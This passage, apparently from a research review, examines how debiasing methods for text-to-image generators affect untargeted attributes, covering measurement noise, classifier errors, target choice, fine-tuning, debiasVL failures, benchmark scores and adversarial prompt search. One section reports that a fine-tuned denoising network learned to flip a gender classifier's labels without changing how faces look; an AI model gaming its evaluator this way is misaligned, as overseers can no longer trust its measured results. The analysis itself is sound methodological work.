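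Correlation also ignores constant errors. If every actual score were 0.2 lower than predicted, the correlation would be perfect, yet some predicted improvements would turn out to be harms. Anyone using the scores as a warning also needs to know how often the predicted sign is right.

The researchers ran a second check with prompt modification on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For example, to balance the environment for nurses, they replaced the original prompt with equal numbers of "A photo of a nurse working indoors" and "A photo of a nurse working outdoors". The average correlation was 0.95, which they call unsurprising because the simulation uses similar prompts. This result mainly shows the measurement is repeatable. The ITI-GEN result is more informative about other mitigations, but it covers only one method on one old model. Through entanglement, a method that edits embeddings or model weights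 could cause side effects that no mixture of counterfactual prompts would reproduce.

### How much is noise?

Shukla and colleagues tested how the scores changed when they used fewer images. Removing 8 of the 48 images per prompt changed the scores by 10.5%, and removing 32 changed them by 31.3%. The earlier version reported changes of 5.5% for removing 8 images and 79% for removing 40.

These tests understate the sampling error because the smaller set is always part of the full one. For a simple share, such as the percentage of women, a completely new set of 48 images would typically differ from the original about three times as much as the set with 8 images removed does.

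Noise also makes a balanced attribute look biased. Distances cannot be negative, so a chance excess of women and a chance excess of men both count as bias. With 48 images, a model that depicts women exactly half the time has an average reading of about 0.115 on the rescaled measure instead of zero:

| Number of images | Average bias reading for a perfectly balanced model | 95% margin of error for the share of women |
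|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.115 | ±14 points |
| 100 | 0.080 | ±10 points |
| 288 | 0.047 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | ±3 points |

This can show an apparent improvement where there is none. The original prompt has 48 images, but the pooled set for six ethnic groups has 288. If gender is perfectly balanced in both, the average reading is 0.115 before and 0.047 after. The average score is then about +0.07, even though balancing ethnicity has not changed the gender balance.

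The same noise can make harm look smaller than it is. In the tennis example, gender was almost perfectly balanced at first. With 48 images per prompt, that starting point would look more biased than it was, so the average score would be about −0.12 instead of −0.21. The problem is smaller when an attribute is far from its target, because chance is then unlikely to reverse the direction of the gap.

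The athlete score is too large to dismiss as this kind of noise. If the original images were close to balanced, the 95% margin of error for the change in the share of women would be about ±15 points, and the gap grew by 20. But the researchers picked this example from a large set. Each model has 1,456 possible side effects (56 pairs of different attributes for each of 26 occupations), and some will look large by chance. The tennis-player figures are better evidence because they show the same shortage of South Asian women with a different prompt and labelling model. Counts of side effects also need caution. For example, the preliminary ITI-GEN study that found harm in over 29% of cases counted any score below zero as harm, however small.

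### Errors in the labels

To test the effect of wrong labels, Shukla and colleagues randomly changed some of MiniGPT-v2's answers. Changing 5% of them altered the scores by 10%, and changing 10% altered the scores by 17.3%.

An equation from Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, helps to explain this. For a classifier that labels people as men or women:

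measured share of women = true share × accuracy on women + (1 − true share) × error rate on men

If the classifier misclassifies men and women at the same rate, e, the measured gap from 50% is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. A 5% error rate makes the measured gap 10% smaller than the true one. Such random errors make both harms and benefits look smaller.

In practice, classifiers often make more errors on one group than another, which can shift the measured share even when overall accuracy is high. Teo and colleagues had people label thousands of generated faces and compared those labels with the output of automatic classifiers. One gender classifier was about 97% accurate, but its estimate of the share of women generated by StyleGAN2, an older face generator, was off by 4.98% of the true value. When CLIP classified images from Stable Diffusion, the error was as high as 9.14%. They point out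 that some published mitigations had claimed improvements smaller than these errors, including one of 2.35%.

If the error rates are known, an evaluator can solve the equation for the true share:

true share = (measured share − error rate on men) / (accuracy on women + accuracy on men − 1)

A correction of this kind cut the StyleGAN2 error from 4.98% to 0.62%. It works only if the error rates come from images similar to those in the audit.

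Accuracy also varies greatly by attribute. Luo and colleagues tested six models on their 1,000 validation images, with ten trained annotators from several ethnic backgrounds providing the correct labels:

| Model | Sex (%) | Race (%) | Age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 71.4 | 37.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4 | 77.1 | 69.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2 | 88.5 | 32.4 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 61.5 |
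| InternVL | 100.0 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| InternVL, fine-tuned on labelled faces | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.2 |

CLIP and MiniCPM-V-2 did about as well as random guessing at sorting people into three age groups. An evaluator using either model could measure a mitigation's effect on gender fairly well but would learn almost nothing about its side effects on age. Accuracy also depends on the test images. In a comparison for *Embedding Arithmetic*, CLIP labelled gender perfectly but again struggled with race.

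MiniGPT-v2, which BiasConnect uses, is not in the table. Shukla's thesis estimates its error rate at roughly 18%, because the model detected 82.8% of the concepts that people saw in sets of ten images. That is a different task from choosing one of two or three labels for a single image. Shukla and colleagues expect fewer errors in BiasConnect and describe the labels for gender, environment and emotion as nearly perfect, but acknowledge that the model sometimes mislabels other attributes.

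Classifier errors are most misleading when they change with the mitigation. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated 26,400 faces from prompts that specified gender, race and, in most cases, a trait such as "happy" or "unhappy". Three gender classifiers misclassified women more often than men, especially women generated with negative traits. The researchers counted a label as wrong if it differed from the gender in the prompt, so the generator may have caused some errors.

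Errors like these could make spillover appear where there is none. Suppose that half the people in every batch are women, and that a classifier labels all men correctly, but only 98% of happy women and 80% of unhappy women. If everyone looks happy, the measured share of women is 49%. If a mitigation makes half the people look unhappy, the measured share falls to 44.5% and the score for emotion's effect on gender is −0.09, even though the actual share of women has not changed.

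An evaluator can check for this problem by testing the classifier separately under each condition. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of how emotion words change the people in generated images, did this for neutral prompts and six emotions. With neutral prompts, gender labels were highly accurate and most age errors were off by one age group. Two English wordings also shifted the demographics in the same direction across eight models. These checks make it unlikely that label errors or an odd choice of words explain the whole effect.

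### The target can reverse the result

In most of their experiments, Shukla and colleagues used equal shares as the target. For computer programmers, they also tried a target based on 48 photographs from Google Images, which they labelled the same way as the generated images. When they simulated balancing formal and informal clothing in images from Kandinsky 2.2, the effect on clothing bias was +0.88 with equal shares as the target and −0.79 with the photographs. Most of the programmers in the photographs wore informal clothes, so dressing half of the generated programmers formally moved the clothing mix away from that in the photographs.

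Both scores would follow if 45 of the 48 generated programmers and 44 of the 48 real ones wore informal clothes, and the simulated mitigation produced an exact half-and-half split:

- equal shares: 2 × |45/48 − 24/48| − 0 = 0.88
- photographs: 2 × |45/48 − 44/48| − 2 × |24/48 − 44/48| = 0.04 − 0.83 = −0.79

Forty-eight photographs are a weak basis for a target. If 44 of them show informal clothes, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 80% to 97%. The photographs a search engine returns may also not represent the workforce.

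BiasConnect measures each attribute against a target the user chooses, but its simulated mitigation always gives every value of the balanced attribute an equal share. To predict the effects of matching each ethnic group's share to the census, an evaluator would have to weight the counterfactual images by the census shares.

### What the labels leave out

A generated person has no identity beyond the picture, so a classifier can only record how that person appears. Viewers may disagree about that appearance, and the available categories limit what an audit can find. Luo and colleagues use only male and female because they consider it unreliable to infer non-binary gender from appearance. They also leave out Hispanic and Latino people because they think a classifier would have to rely on stereotypes to recognise them. BiasConnect includes a Hispanic category, so it depends on the kind of judgement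 that Luo and colleagues avoid.

Merging categories can hide side effects too. The race classifier that Plitsis and colleagues used for evaluation puts White, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one group. If a mitigation replaced every Latino person with a White one, the measured racial mix would stay the same. BiasConnect's "fit" category similarly includes everyone who isn't visibly blind and has no hearing aid or wheelchair.

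Labels for gender, race and age also capture little of how a model portrays people. Doh and colleagues measured how numerically similar faces were to those generated with the words "attractive" and "unattractive". In Stable Diffusion 3.5, women generated without any trait word were closer to the attractive faces, while men were closer to the unattractive ones. A mitigation that added women with this look could meet its gender target while spreading a narrow standard of beauty.

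Automatic judgements seem less reliable for these subtler qualities. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for stereotypes in generated images, human and vision-language model ratings correlated at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age. For the remaining categories, the correlation was 0.51 with one model and 0.60 with another.

Overall demographic shares do not show who appears together in group scenes. If half the images show only women and half show only men, the total is balanced but no image is mixed. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) found that Embedding Arithmetic made the people within each image less diverse than they were without mitigation. An audit that labelled only the main person in each image would miss this.

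### An audit in seven steps

An evaluator who has access to both the original and the mitigated model doesn't need to simulate the mitigation. A direct comparison can avoid many of these problems if the evaluator works in the following order:

1. Choose the attributes, their categories and a target for each before generating any images. Include attributes that the mitigation does not target. Have people label a sample of images from both models, to check whether the classifier's error rates change with the mitigation.

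2. Fix the prompts and the sampler settings, and use exactly the same ones for both models. Include some prompts that the developers did not use to tune the mitigation.

3. Generate a baseline from the original model with as many images as the mitigated model will produce, so that noise inflates both bias readings to a similar degree. A second baseline with different random seeds shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

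4. Pair the seeds. The seed determines the random noise from which an image starts, so using the same seed in both models gives pairs of images that often differ only in what the mitigation changed. Suppose that in 200 pairs, 30 people change from women to men and 10 change from men to women. The share of women falls by 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points. With two unrelated sets of 200 images, the margin would be about ±10 points, and the fall could be chance.

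5. Record all the labels for each image together, so that combinations such as older Black women can be counted. BiasConnect's eight attributes have 6,912 possible combinations, far too many to measure with a few hundred images. Even gender, age and ethnicity alone have 36. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which combinations matter most and generate enough images to measure them.

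6. Report a confidence interval for every change, along with the actual shares, so that readers can apply a different target. For attributes with two values, the change in the share itself is more informative than the change in distance, because it has a direction and chance does not inflate it. Without paired seeds, measuring a change in a share near 50% to within ±5 points takes about 770 images from each model.

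7. Correct for the number of comparisons. With 1,456 possible side effects and the usual 5% threshold, about 73 would appear significant even if the mitigation had none. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00003. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported effects.

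The test also has to compare the right sets of images. The earlier version of BiasConnect kept only pairs of attributes with a p-value below 0.0001, a strict threshold, but its test compared the counterfactual groups with one another, not with the original images. If adding any ethnicity to the prompt made athletes look ten years older, the groups would all have the same ages and the test would find nothing. Comparing the mitigated images directly with the baseline would reveal the shift.

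## What happened when debiased image generators were checked on attributes left untargeted?

When researchers debiased image generators on one attribute and measured the effects on others, the results were mixed. One method, debiasVL, clearly worsened racial bias when it targeted gender, and gender bias when it targeted race. Another, which adds a sentence to the prompt, clearly reduced racial bias when it targeted gender. Most other side effects were too small to distinguish from the variation between prompts. All these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both from 2022, so the effects may differ in newer models.

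### How often did other attributes get worse?

Shukla and colleagues ran the broadest test, a preliminary study of ITI-GEN covering eight attributes and 26 occupations. They counted any decline, however small, as harm, and found it in 29.4% of cases.

It is unclear whether the 29.4% includes the effect of each mitigation on its own target. If it does, it covers 1,664 scores instead of 1,456, and about 489 of them were harmful. If every mitigation also improved its own target, all of those harmful results were side effects, and 33.6% of the 1,456 side effects were harmful.

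A mitigation that did nothing could still appear to cause harm, because batches of images from the same model vary by chance. If a model generates equal numbers of men and women on average, a second batch of 48 images will be further from an equal split than the first 42.5% of the time, closer 42.5% of the time, and equally far 15% of the time. If the model generates only men, both batches will have the same gender split and no harm will appear. The rate of apparent harm expected from chance therefore lies between zero and almost half, depending on how skewed the attributes are. Shukla and colleagues do not report this rate, so the 29.4% cannot show that ITI-GEN caused any harm.

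The figure may even be consistent with a net benefit. An ineffective mitigation would produce about as many improvements as declines, whereas ITI-GEN improved other attributes more often than it worsened them, unless more than 41% of the scores were exactly zero.

Some of those improvements may not be real. ITI-GEN often produced visual artifacts. In a separate experiment that mitigated two to five attributes at once, 92.8% of ITI-GEN's images contained a recognisable person, compared with 99% for a method that only changed the prompt. If poor images made the labelling model guess more often, its labels would be split more evenly between categories and bias would seem to fall.

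A second baseline from the unmodified model would have shown how much of the 29.4% was due to chance. The sizes of the declines also matter, since scores of −0.01 and −0.40 count as equally harmful in the rate.

### Fine-tuning a model towards a chosen mix

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, tested fewer attributes but published enough detail to weigh the side effects. Their method trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 to match a target distribution. For gender, it works as follows:

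1. The model generates 24 images from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender of the largest face in each.
2. An algorithm assigns a gender to each image so that the batch would match the target with as little change as possible. If 18 faces look male and the target is an equal split, it assigns "female" to the six that look least clearly male. It repeats this for many random draws from the target distribution and ignores images that do not receive the same gender in at least 80% of the draws.
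3. The alignment loss is the sum of −log(p) over the remaining images, divided by 24, where p is the classifier's probability for the assigned gender. The loss is large when the classifier disagrees with the assignment.
4. Two penalties discourage unrealistic faces and departures from the picture that the original model would have drawn from the same noise.
5. Training adjusts a small add-on to the text encoder to reduce the total, and the process repeats 10,000 times.

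The fifth step requires estimating how each adjustment affects the finished picture through about 20 denoising steps. An exact calculation multiplies the effects of successive steps, and the result becomes so large and erratic that training fails. Shen and colleagues avoided this by treating each half-finished picture as a fixed input.

The alignment loss has no term for untargeted attributes. The penalty for departing from the original picture should limit spillover, but when a face needs to change gender, the penalty is weakest on the face region, where spillover would be most visible. It is only 1/25 of the penalty on images that can stay as they are, so the model can also change the person's apparent age or race.

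### Gender and race, one at a time

Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They sorted people into two genders and four racial groups, one of which combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino people. For each prompt, they calculated bias as the average gap between the shares of any two groups:

bias = sum over all pairs of groups of |share of one − share of the other| / (number of pairs)

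With K groups, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The bias is greatest when everyone belongs to one group. That group then differs by 1 from each of the K − 1 others, while the others do not differ from one another, so the maximum is:

(K − 1) / [K(K − 1)/2] = 2/K

This is 1 for two genders, 0.5 for four racial groups, and 0.25 for the eight combinations of gender and race. The published scores are therefore not comparable across attributes. The original model scored 0.67 for gender and 0.42 for race, which makes gender look like the larger problem, but racial bias was at 84% of its maximum and gender bias at 67%. The following table divides every score by its maximum, so that 1 always means that everyone belongs to one group:

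| Mitigation | Target | Gender bias | Racial bias | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning | Gender | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning | Race | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning | Both | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Concept Algebra | Gender | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Unified Concept Editing | Gender | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Unified Concept Editing | Race | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
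| Ethical Intervention | Gender | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Ethical Intervention | Race | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| debiasVL | Gender | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| debiasVL | Race | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Fine-tuning for gender cut gender bias by 0.44 and raised racial bias by 0.04. Fine-tuning for race cut racial bias by 0.60 and raised gender bias by 0.07, with the average gender split going from about 84:16 to 87:13. If these side effects are real, each was about a tenth the size of the improvement in the targeted attribute.

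They may not be real. The published scores come with a measure of spread, such as 0.67 ± 0.29 for the original gender bias, which appears to be the standard deviation across the 50 occupations. Dividing a standard deviation by √50 gives the uncertainty of the average. From these figures, it is possible to calculate an approximate 95% margin of error for each side effect:

| Mitigation | Change in racial bias when targeting gender | Change in gender bias when targeting race |
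|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +0.04 ± 0.05 | +0.07 ± 0.11 |
| Concept Algebra | −0.02 ± 0.05 | Not tested |
| Unified Concept Editing | +0.02 ± 0.05 | −0.05 ± 0.12 |
| Ethical Intervention | −0.10 ± 0.06 | −0.09 ± 0.11 |
| debiasVL | +0.14 ± 0.04 | +0.17 ± 0.09 |

Five of the nine changes are harmful and four are beneficial, but only three exceed their margins: the two harms from debiasVL and one benefit from Ethical Intervention. The margins were calculated as if the original and mitigated results were independent, although both come from the same 50 occupations. Comparing each occupation's results before and after mitigation would probably be more precise, and might show that the small harms from fine-tuning were real. This would require numerical results for each occupation, which Shen and colleagues present only as charts.

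Ethical Intervention, the simplest of the methods, adds a phrase to the prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". The versions for gender and race had almost the same effect on both attributes, which suggests that the phrase works as a general request for diversity, whichever attribute it names. The benefit was modest, and racial bias was still at 74% of its maximum after the intervention.

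The combined score can also be misleading, because a strong skew in one attribute can hide a large improvement in another. Fine-tuning for gender removed about two-thirds of gender bias but lowered the combined score only from 0.84 to 0.80. Such a small drop can occur without any harmful interaction between gender and race. If 88% of the people belonged to the largest racial group, the other three groups were equally rare, and every group had the same gender split, the combined score would match the original model's. Perfect gender balance would then lower it only to 0.72, because most of the eight combinations of gender and race would still be rare.

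### The effect on age

After fine-tuning for gender and race but not age, the average share of people whom an age classifier labelled as old (about 40 or over) fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. Shen and colleagues chose 25% as their target for age, so the gap from the target grew from 4.8 to 10.3 points. With a target of equal shares (50%), it would have grown from 29.8 to 35.3 points.

However, the average conceals large differences between occupations. The original model showed senators only as old people, while some other occupations included hardly any. The standard deviation across occupations was 26.3 points before the mitigation and 21.6 after it, so the occupations had become more alike. Both the spread and the average matter for how far a typical occupation is from the target:

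typical distance = √(spread² + gap between the average and the target²)

With a target of 25%, this distance fell from 26.7 to 23.9 points, even though the average moved away from the target. With equal shares as the target, it rose from 39.7 to 41.4 points. The same images therefore show less age bias by one reasonable standard and more by another. The 5.5-point fall in the average is also uncertain, because its margin of error, calculated as for gender and race, is about 9 points.

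When the researchers included age in the training, the average share of old people was 24.8% and the spread shrank to 9.1 points. Gender and racial bias stayed almost the same. The researchers had set the age target separately within each combination of gender and race so that the model could not meet it by generating, for example, young white women and old Black men.

### A mitigation that worsened its own target

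The most serious failure in these experiments affected the targeted attribute itself. When Shen and colleagues used debiasVL to reduce gender bias, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.98, so the images for almost every occupation showed only one gender. Racial bias also reached 98% of its maximum.

debiasVL removes the gender component from the prompt's embedding. A likely explanation for the failure is that an embedding without that component is not an instruction to draw men and women equally often. The image network still has to give each face a gender, and it may fall back on the same one every time. Before the mitigation, the embeddings for different occupations could pull in different directions. Afterwards, they have less to distinguish them by gender, so a default in the image network could dominate across all occupations. The small spread of the new scores (0.10, compared with 0.29 before)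 fits this explanation but does not prove it.

The failure depended heavily on the details. Shen and colleagues tried debiasVL with two versions of Stable Diffusion, two prompt templates and two sets of training occupations. It worsened gender bias in four of the eight combinations:

| Model and prompt | No mitigation | debiasVL, original training occupations | debiasVL, 1,000 training occupations |
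|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, "A photo of a …" | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, "a photo of the face of a …, a person" | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, "A photo of a …" | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, "a photo of the face of a …, a person" | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The largest improvement and the largest deterioration both occurred on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training on more occupations made the result much better for one combination and much worse for another. The method's developers had tested it on version 2.1 with 80 training occupations, where it reduced gender bias.

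*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas) reproduces figures from an earlier comparison in which debiasVL was more successful. It reduced gender skew for librarians (from 0.86 to 0.34), teachers (from 0.42 to 0.11) and doctors (from 0.78 to 0.50), but increased it for analysts (from 0.58 to 0.71). An average over the four professions would show a clear improvement despite the increase for analysts.

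debiasVL did reduce racial bias in Shen and colleagues' main test, from 0.84 to 0.76, but gender bias rose by twice as much, from 0.67 to 0.84. This is the clearest case in their results of a mitigation that improved its target at the expense of another attribute. The method's sensitivity to the prompt and the model means that the trade-off might not recur elsewhere.

### Changing the label but not the face

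Shen and colleagues also found a way for their own method to reduce measured bias without producing the intended people. They compared the results of fine-tuning different parts of the model to reduce gender bias:

| Part of the model | Gender bias | Similarity to the original images (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned tokens before the prompt | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Denoising network | 0.22 | 0.90 |
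| Text encoder and denoising network | 0.17 | 0.80 |

On these figures, fine-tuning the denoising network reduced bias as much as fine-tuning the text encoder, and the pictures stayed much closer to the originals. But when the lead author inspected the pictures, the classifier's gender labels for some faces did not match the gender they appeared to have. The model had learned to make small changes that altered the classifier's label but not the gender a human viewer would see, which may partly explain why the pictures had changed so little.

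Training encourages this because the loss depends on the classifier's output and the denoising network directly controls fine detail. The researchers trained separate classifiers for evaluation, but two classifiers can share the same weaknesses. They recommend fine-tuning the text encoder or the learned tokens instead of the denoising network, so that the model has to rely on what it has already learned about how men and women look. Their main results come from fine-tuning the text encoder.

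The paper does not report how many faces had misleading labels, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 0.67 to 0.22 was genuine. Only one person made the judgements. A related problem appeared after training on a broader mixture of prompts, including sports and personal descriptions. More of the generated people seemed to blend male and female characteristics. A two-category classifier has to label each of them a man or a woman, so a batch of ambiguous faces could be counted as an even mix of men and women.

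### When the overall score improves

Results on the benchmark BiasIG are more favourable. Luo and colleagues tested three mitigations on Stable Diffusion 1.5: Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, Fair Diffusion, and PreciseDebias, which uses a language model to add demographic terms to the prompt. All three improved the overall score by far more than the unmodified model's score varied between repeated runs (86.51 and 86.57 in two runs with eight images per prompt).

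The overall score combines sex, race and age. For each attribute, Luo and colleagues compare the generated shares with real-world figures, using US workforce statistics for sex and age in each occupation and world population figures for race. The score is based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

score = 100 × (cosine similarity + 1) / 2

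Because shares are never negative, the cosine similarity cannot fall below 0 and the score cannot fall below 50. The range is often much narrower. If the target is half men and half women, a model that draws only men still scores 85.4, so small differences in the score can reflect large differences in the images.

The 2026 paper on BiasIG gives only overall scores for the three mitigations. The earlier version, BIGbench, in which Luo and colleagues reported the same overall scores, also breaks them down by attribute:

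| Mitigation | Sex | Race | Age | Simple average of the three | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.85 | 85.24 | 79.02 | 87.04 | 86.64 |
| Fair Diffusion | 98.13 | 86.04 | 80.57 | 88.25 | 89.18 |
| PreciseDebias | 94.92 | 96.58 | 78.65 | 90.05 | 93.44 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.74 | 92.93 | 82.86 | 91.51 | 92.29 |

PreciseDebias had the best overall score, but it scored lower than the unmodified model on sex and age. A gain of 11.3 points on race outweighed losses of 1.9 on sex and 0.4 on age. The loss on sex is larger than it looks, because for a single prompt with an equal-shares target, a fall from 96.85 to 94.92 would correspond to the gender split moving from about 69:31 to 74:26. An average over attributes hides such a decline whenever another attribute improves enough. The ranking also depends on how the attributes are weighted, and fine-tuning would come first if all three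 counted equally.

By contrast, the scores for fine-tuning and Fair Diffusion rose on all three attributes. The higher age score for fine-tuning seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that the share of old people fell. The two studies used different prompts, age groups and targets, so both results could be correct. Luo and colleagues also don't specify which of the fine-tuned models they tested.

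The published scores have deeper problems. Fair Diffusion's overall score rose by 2.54 points, which no fixed weighting of the three attributes could produce, because none of their scores rose by more than 1.55. Another set of tables in BIGbench gives separate results for prompts about characteristics, occupations and social relations. PreciseDebias scores 83.71, 83.79 and 85.22 on race in those tables, but 96.58 across all prompts, even though an average of the three could not be higher than 85.22. The three separate scores are also below the unmodified model's 85.83, 84.71 and 86.93, so these tables show a slight decline in racial balance, while the tables for all prompts combined show a large improvement.

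Luo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which affects the most successful mitigation in their comparison. Until they do, the overall scores are weak evidence that the mitigations reduced bias without side effects, and the attribute scores are equally weak evidence of harm.

BiasIG also measures whether a model associates favourable words, such as "rich", with some groups and unfavourable words, such as "poor", with others. A value above 50 means that this pattern is stronger than a tendency to prefer the same groups for both kinds of word. All three mitigations lowered the value from 64.0 to between 55.9 and 58.3. Demographic shares alone would miss this improvement, but even a value of 50 would mean only that the two patterns were equally strong, and both could still be present. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the mitigated models still followed prompts that specify a person's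 sex, race or age.

### Balancing without a named target

Korada and colleagues tested SelfDebias, a method that targets no named attribute. They generated 2,000 images from a prompt and grouped them by visual similarity, without demographic labels. When the model generates a new batch, SelfDebias nudges the half-finished images towards a more even spread across the groups.

Gender, race and age all became more balanced in pictures of faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers measured bias as the distance between the average classifier output and equal shares. As a percentage of the maximum distance, which differs by attribute, gender bias fell from 45% to 2%, racial bias from 45% to 27%, and age bias from 60% to 33%. Image quality also fell, as a standard measure of the difference between generated and reference images rose from 72.4 to 87.1 (lower is better).

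This is evidence that one intervention can improve several attributes, but only partly evidence of beneficial spillover, because the method was in effect targeting gender and race. One group consisted mainly of men, another of people with darker skin, and another of people with Asian features. Age is a better candidate for spillover because none of the groups the researchers describe corresponds to it.

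The balance was also much better for gender alone than for combinations of attributes. The distance for gender fell by 95%, while the distance for race, age and gender together fell by only 23%, from 0.385 to 0.297.

A simpler version of SelfDebias used only two groups, which corresponded to men and women, so it acted as a gender mitigation. It balanced gender almost exactly, and it would have been a cleaner test of spillover if Korada and colleagues had also reported its effects on race and age.

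## Does the balance hold when the prompt changes?

Researchers mostly test debiased image generators on short prompts such as "A photo of the face of a doctor". Real requests often add clothes, objects, a setting or a mood, and many debiased models lose some of their balance on these longer prompts. Most of the evidence concerns bias that the mitigation never removed, but a few results show bias that it increased. Detecting an increase requires comparing the original and debiased models on the same prompts.

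### Searching for prompts that bring bias back

Plitsis and colleagues built a program, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, that looks for natural-sounding prompts with skewed results. To find prompts that favour men, it works as follows:

1. A language model starts from "A photo of a person working as a" and proposes ways to continue, under instructions not to mention gender.
2. The image network processes ten half-finished pictures with each candidate text. A small classifier reads the network's internal activity and estimates how likely each picture is to show a man.
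3. The program scores each text as log(probability of the text) + λ × log(average probability of a man). The first term favours natural wording, and a larger λ puts more weight on bias.
4. It keeps the best ten of 100 candidates and repeats the process, one word or part of a word at a time, until the prompt is complete.

One prompt takes about 2.4 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The researchers collected 100 prompts per test, discarded any that gave away the gender, generated ten new pictures from each of the rest and labelled them with a separate classifier. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions of it: Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned model, and DiffLens, which is Shi and colleagues' method of editing sparse features. The table gives the percentage of men:

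| Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, occupation only | 53 | 49 | 31 |
| From a language model | 69 | 59 | 44 |
| From a language model told to favour men subtly | 85 | 73 | 46 |
| From the search (λ = 100) | 91 | 76 | 67 |

In the last row, the program searched separately for each model, so the row is not a before-and-after comparison. The two middle rows are closer to one. Their published fluency scores are identical for the original and fine-tuned models, which suggests that both models received the same prompts. If so, fine-tuning cut the share of men from 19 to 9 points above half on the ordinary prompts, removing about half of the skew, and from 35 to 23 points on the slanted ones, removing about a third.

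DiffLens may have made the gender balance worse. On the same hand-written prompts, the share of men fell from 53% to 31%, which is further from half. But the original model's 53% is close to half only because occupations that skew male and female cancel out. Individual occupations could still be closer to an even split than before, which can't be determined from the averages.

Telling a language model to write prompts that favour men skewed the fine-tuned model's gender balance almost as much as an elaborate search for such prompts, and the difference was within the margin of error. Ordinary prompts from a language model upset the racial balance more than prompts from the search did. The fine-tuned model's target for the category that combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino people was about 25%. The actual share was 28% on hand-written prompts, 40% on prompts from the search and 48% on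 ordinary prompts from the language model.

The strongest prompts also sound less ordinary. GPT-5 rated the plausibility of prompts from the search at λ = 100 at 2.60 on average, compared with 3.80 for hand-written ones. Some of the published examples are also not neutral, such as one that mentions a doctor's commitment to "her patient's well-being". Individual examples rest on very few pictures. A medical professional with a stethoscope came out male in six of nine labelled pictures and one with a clipboard in three of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. The averages over many prompts are much more reliable.

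Plitsis and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model for another 2,000 steps on prompts from the search. A new search for prompts that favour men reached only 47%, compared with 71% after the same amount of extra training on standard occupation prompts. The narrow range of training prompts was therefore probably part of the problem. However, the new search targeted only prompts that favour men, so a general shift towards women is also possible.

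### An assistant in a pink hat

*How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2026) studies prompts that combine a person with an object or a colour, such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". The extra words carry their own associations. In CLIP's embeddings, "pink" is close to pictures of women and "hat" to pictures of men.

The researchers propose a bias adherence score to measure how much the added words contribute. It has three parts:

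- weight of a word = exp[(similarity to the occupation + similarity to a gender) / τ], where τ controls how sharply the weights differ
- context share = weight of the added words / weight of all the words, including the occupation
- score = the larger of |context share − 0.5| for men and for women

A score of 0 means that the occupation and the added words contribute equally. Despite its name, the score measures how unevenly the words contribute, not how biased the pictures will be, so it can be high when no gender association exists. Suppose that τ is 1, and that an occupation and one added word each have a similarity of 0.3 to both genders and 0.5 to each other. The added word's weight is exp(0.8) = 2.23, and the occupation's weight is exp(1.3) = 3.67 because its similarity to itself is 1. The context share is then 0.38 and the score is 0.12, even though neither word leans towards men or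 women.

Li, Chang and Chen measured gender imbalance in the generated images with a discrepancy score, where 0 is an equal split and higher values mean more skew. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 200 images for each of 36 occupations. Of the existing mitigations, SelfDisc edits a direction inside the network, DGDebias steers the denoising steps towards a target distribution, and FairQueue starts with a plain prompt and later switches to a learned one. CBC (context-bias control) is their own method.

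| Prompt | Original | SelfDisc | DGDebias | FairQueue | CBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO, alone | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CEO, with additions | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Mechanic, alone | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Mechanic, with additions | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Nurse, alone | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Nurse, with additions | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
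| All occupations, alone | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All occupations, with additions | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For CEOs, DGDebias almost eliminated the bias on the short prompt but removed only a third of it when the prompt included accessories.

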